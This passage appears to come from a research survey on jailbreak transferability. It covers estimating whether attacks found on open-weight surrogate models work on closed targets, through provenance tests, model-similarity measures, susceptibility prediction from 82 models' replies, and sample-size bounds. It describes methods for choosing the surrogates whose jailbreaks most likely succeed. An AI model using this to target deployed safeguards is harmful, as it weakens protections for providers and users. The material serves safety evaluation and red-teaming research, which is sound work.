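A more useful public fact would be that a company built its closed model from a particular open-weight one. In the controlled experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two models with the same base model had almost the same weaknesses. Their vulnerabilities to individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for separate training runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Knowing that two companies trained on similar public text is therefore little help in predicting which jailbreaks their models share.

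The training data had more influence on how often a model was jailbroken, accounting for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, although the margin of error was wide (12% to 70%). All these models had a billion parameters or fewer, and the closest pairs differed only in the order of their later training examples. A company adapting an open-weight model would probably change much more.

If a company doesn't name its base model, the model's replies may reveal it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only replies to queries. More than 90% of the pairs it flagged as related were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs. *Stemma* (2026) presents another test, which uses token probabilities from the suspected ancestor but only text from the other model. The test assumes that the service doesn't detect or filter its queries.

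Jailbreak results can also identify a relative of the target. In the controlled experiment, 50 random jailbreak prompts matched a model to its closest relative among 75 candidates 98% of the time. An evaluator could then use the relative's known results to predict which other prompts would work on the target. This requires an open-weight relative, which a closed model trained from scratch may not have.

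### Comparing ordinary replies

Harmless replies can also give a measure of similarity between unrelated models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia many times. They compared continuations position by position and counted how often the characters or tokens matched. The distance between two models P and Q is then

distance = average match within P + average match within Q − 2 × average match between P and Q

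Suppose two continuations from the same model match at 30% of positions on average, whether the model is P or Q, and a continuation from P matches one from Q at 20%. The distance is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If P and Q were the same model, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero.

With ten samples per prompt, the test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, except between some versions of Llama. The paper also measured distances among 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI. Models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size, though GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were not close.

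The test may be most useful as a sign that an old measurement of jailbreak transfer is out of date. If a target's replies to the same harmless prompts have changed, its ASR_T may have changed too. The test can also check whether a hosted surrogate matches its released weights. In summer 2024, audits costing less than a dollar each found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

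However, a new filter for harmful requests could leave every Wikipedia continuation unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to exam questions and prompts from two jailbreak benchmarks, but warns that the test shows nothing about prompts outside the sample.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions instead of their wording. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

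CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option about 81.3% of the time. If they actually choose the same option 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. CAPA can be computed from answers alone, but it can also use token probabilities, so that a model giving an option 51% doesn't count as completely disagreeing with a model giving it 49%.

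Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. The best open-weight and closed models might therefore share more weaknesses over time, but the study looked at mistakes on exam questions, not jailbreaks. Neither this study nor Gao and colleagues' tested whether its measure predicts jailbreak transfer.

The correction for chance would also help compare jailbreak results. Suppose 5% of prompts work on each of two models, and the successes are unrelated. The models disagree on only 9.5% of the prompts, so λ can be as low as 0.095, but only 5% of the surrogate's jailbreaks work on the target. The low disagreement comes almost entirely from prompts that fail on both models, and a score corrected for chance would be zero.

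### Predicting susceptibility from 82 models' replies

The most direct attempt to predict jailbreak susceptibility from a model's replies is *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, which Helm, Liu and Yang published in May 2026. They collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers. The models ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to closed models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

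The test prompts, or probes, were the last messages of 2,622 multi-turn jailbreaks from a collection called MultiBreak, which the researchers sent as single prompts. They covered 11 harmful categories and one non-harmful category. The method has four steps:

1. Send a small set of probes to every model and convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Measure how far apart each pair of models' replies to the same probes are.
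3. Place the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as closely as possible.
4. Predict a new model's ASR from its position on the map and the known ASRs of the other models.

The researchers tested this on the 79 models with complete results. In each of 200 random splits, they used 50 models with known ASRs to make predictions about the other 29. They predicted either a model's ASR on all 2,622 probes or whether it was among the most susceptible quarter of models.

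The metric for the second task is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if a method finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.25. With 50 probes, about 98% fewer than the full set, the AUPRC was 0.94.

That figure comes from a weighted average of the map's prediction and the share of the 50 probes that worked on the new model, with 84% of the weight on the share. The map alone had an AUPRC of 0.87. Compared with using the share alone, including the map's prediction reduced the average error in predicted ASR by only 0.3 percentage points.

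The map helped much more when there were very few probes. With five probes, adding the map to the count reduced the average error by 5.2 points. The best combination of methods was still off by 10.8 points on average.

A map built from replies to the non-harmful probes predicted attack success rates about as well as one built from a typical harmful category. An outsider might therefore be able to estimate these rates roughly without sending any harmful requests. But the probes came from a jailbreak collection, and replies to ordinary questions might be less informative.

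Random splits probably make the task easier than predicting a new generation of closed models. For example, the collection included three versions of GPT-4o, so one could be in the test group while a very similar one was in the known group. The map usually beat guessing the average ASR for the same provider, though, so its accuracy didn't come only from distinguishing model families.

The main results also rely on searching for refusal phrases, which Nguyen and colleagues found can greatly overstate success. When Helm and colleagues used a language model as the judge on a subset of probes, ASRs were lower but the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.87). The study is therefore better evidence of which models are more susceptible than of their exact ASRs.

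In a second experiment, the researchers gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds before a user's message. The model's ASR ranged from 22% to 80% across these prompts. An outsider who knows exactly which model a service uses, but not its system prompt, could therefore still be very uncertain about the service's ASR.

### Susceptibility and transfer

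Helm and colleagues predict how often a broad collection of jailbreaks works on a model. The transfer rate from a particular surrogate can be quite different. Suppose half of a collection works on the surrogate and a fifth works on the target:

- If everything that works on the target also works on the surrogate, 40% of the surrogate's jailbreaks transfer.
- If the successes are unrelated, 20% transfer.
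- If no prompt works on both, none transfer.

The target's overall ASR is 20% in all three cases.

Shortened safety tests have the same limitation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) both borrow a method from educational testing, in which every question has a difficulty and every student an ability. Here the students are models and the ability is refusing harmful requests. In the simplest version,

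probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Researchers estimate each prompt's difficulty from the results of models that have already taken the full test. They then use a new model's replies to a few prompts to estimate its ability and predict its score on the rest. An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, so it spends few queries on prompts that the model would almost certainly refuse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses data from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks.

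This simplest version assumes that the same prompts are hardest for every model to refuse, so it can't represent a weakness that only two models share. But the hardest prompts often differ between models. In the controlled experiment with identically trained models, the best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for a model from another training run on the same data in only 27% of pairs.

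A few test attacks can measure transfer if the evaluator draws them from the jailbreaks that worked on the surrogate. The map could also help if the evaluator used the rates at which this surrogate's jailbreaks worked on the other models instead of those models' overall ASRs. Helm and colleagues didn't try this.

### The cost of testing directly

Anyone allowed to send jailbreaks to the target can measure ASR_T with surprisingly few of them. Ben-David and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in one of their proofs, and it also gives the number of prompts needed here. For n independent prompts that each either work or fail,

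Pr(|measured ASR_T − true ASR_T| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence, set ε to 0.1 and the right-hand side to 0.05:

2e^(−0.02n) = 0.05, so n = ln(40) / 0.02 = 184.4

So 185 prompts are enough.

Compare this with the number of samples needed to reduce the sampling term in Theorem 2 to 0.1. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, as in the product-review experiment, the VC dimension is 1,601. At the same 95% confidence, the number of samples m from each domain has to satisfy

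4 √[(2 × 1,601 × ln(2m) + ln(40)) / m] = 0.1

The solution is m of about 97.8 million. At that value, ln(2m) is 19.09 and the fraction is 0.000625. Its square root is 0.025, and four times that is 0.1.

The theorem therefore needs more than 500,000 times as many samples from each domain. The comparison is a little unfair to the theorem, because those samples don't need labels and the guarantee covers every classifier in H. But an evaluator needs only one rate, and even 98 million of those samples wouldn't be enough to estimate λ. When both models receive the same prompts, estimating their disagreement rate to within 0.1 also takes 185 queries to the target.

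The guaranteed margin of error shrinks from 19 percentage points with 50 prompts to 5 points with 738 and 2 points with 4,612.

The prompts also have to be drawn independently from the collection of interest. Testing 185 rewordings of one jailbreak would reveal little about the other jailbreaks in that collection. The calculation doesn't account for a judge's mistakes or for changes to the service after the test.

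### When is a similarity estimate still useful?

Sometimes an evaluator can't send harmful queries, perhaps because the provider would suspend the account. Helm and colleagues' results with non-harmful probes suggest that the evaluator may still be able to roughly estimate the target's general susceptibility. To learn how far off such estimates tend to be for transfer, the evaluator would first have to try the method on targets with known transfer rates.

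Similarity can also help a developer choose a defence. Helm and colleagues tested short examples of refusals that a developer can place before each prompt, and found the best one for each of 23 models. For other models, borrowing the defence from the most similar of the 23 cut the ASR by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for borrowing from a random model by the same provider. With the stricter judge, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points (22.1 versus 21.2). The defences also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by the models they were chosen for, from 73% to 41%.

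Another case is when an evaluator wants to rank many surrogates, say 100 open-weight models, by how well their jailbreaks transfer to one closed model. To be 95% confident that all 100 estimates are within 10 points, the evaluator needs 415 prompts from each surrogate, or 41,500 queries to the target. A single set of harmless replies from the target is enough to compare it with all 100 surrogates. Gao and colleagues used 2,500 replies per model to estimate their distances. The evaluator could then test only the five most similar surrogates, with 265 jailbreaks from each, for a total of 3,825 queries including the 2,500 harmless ones.

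If similarity were useless for predicting transfer, the five surrogates would be no better than a random selection, but their measured transfer rates would still be sound. However, the most dangerous surrogate might be among the 95 that the evaluator didn't test.

The benefit also depends on how much the surrogates differ. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, switching between two Llama surrogates changed the ASR by only 5 to 8 points on each target. If most surrogates are that close, even a perfect ranking would improve the ASR little, and direct tests accurate to 10 points couldn't reliably rank them.
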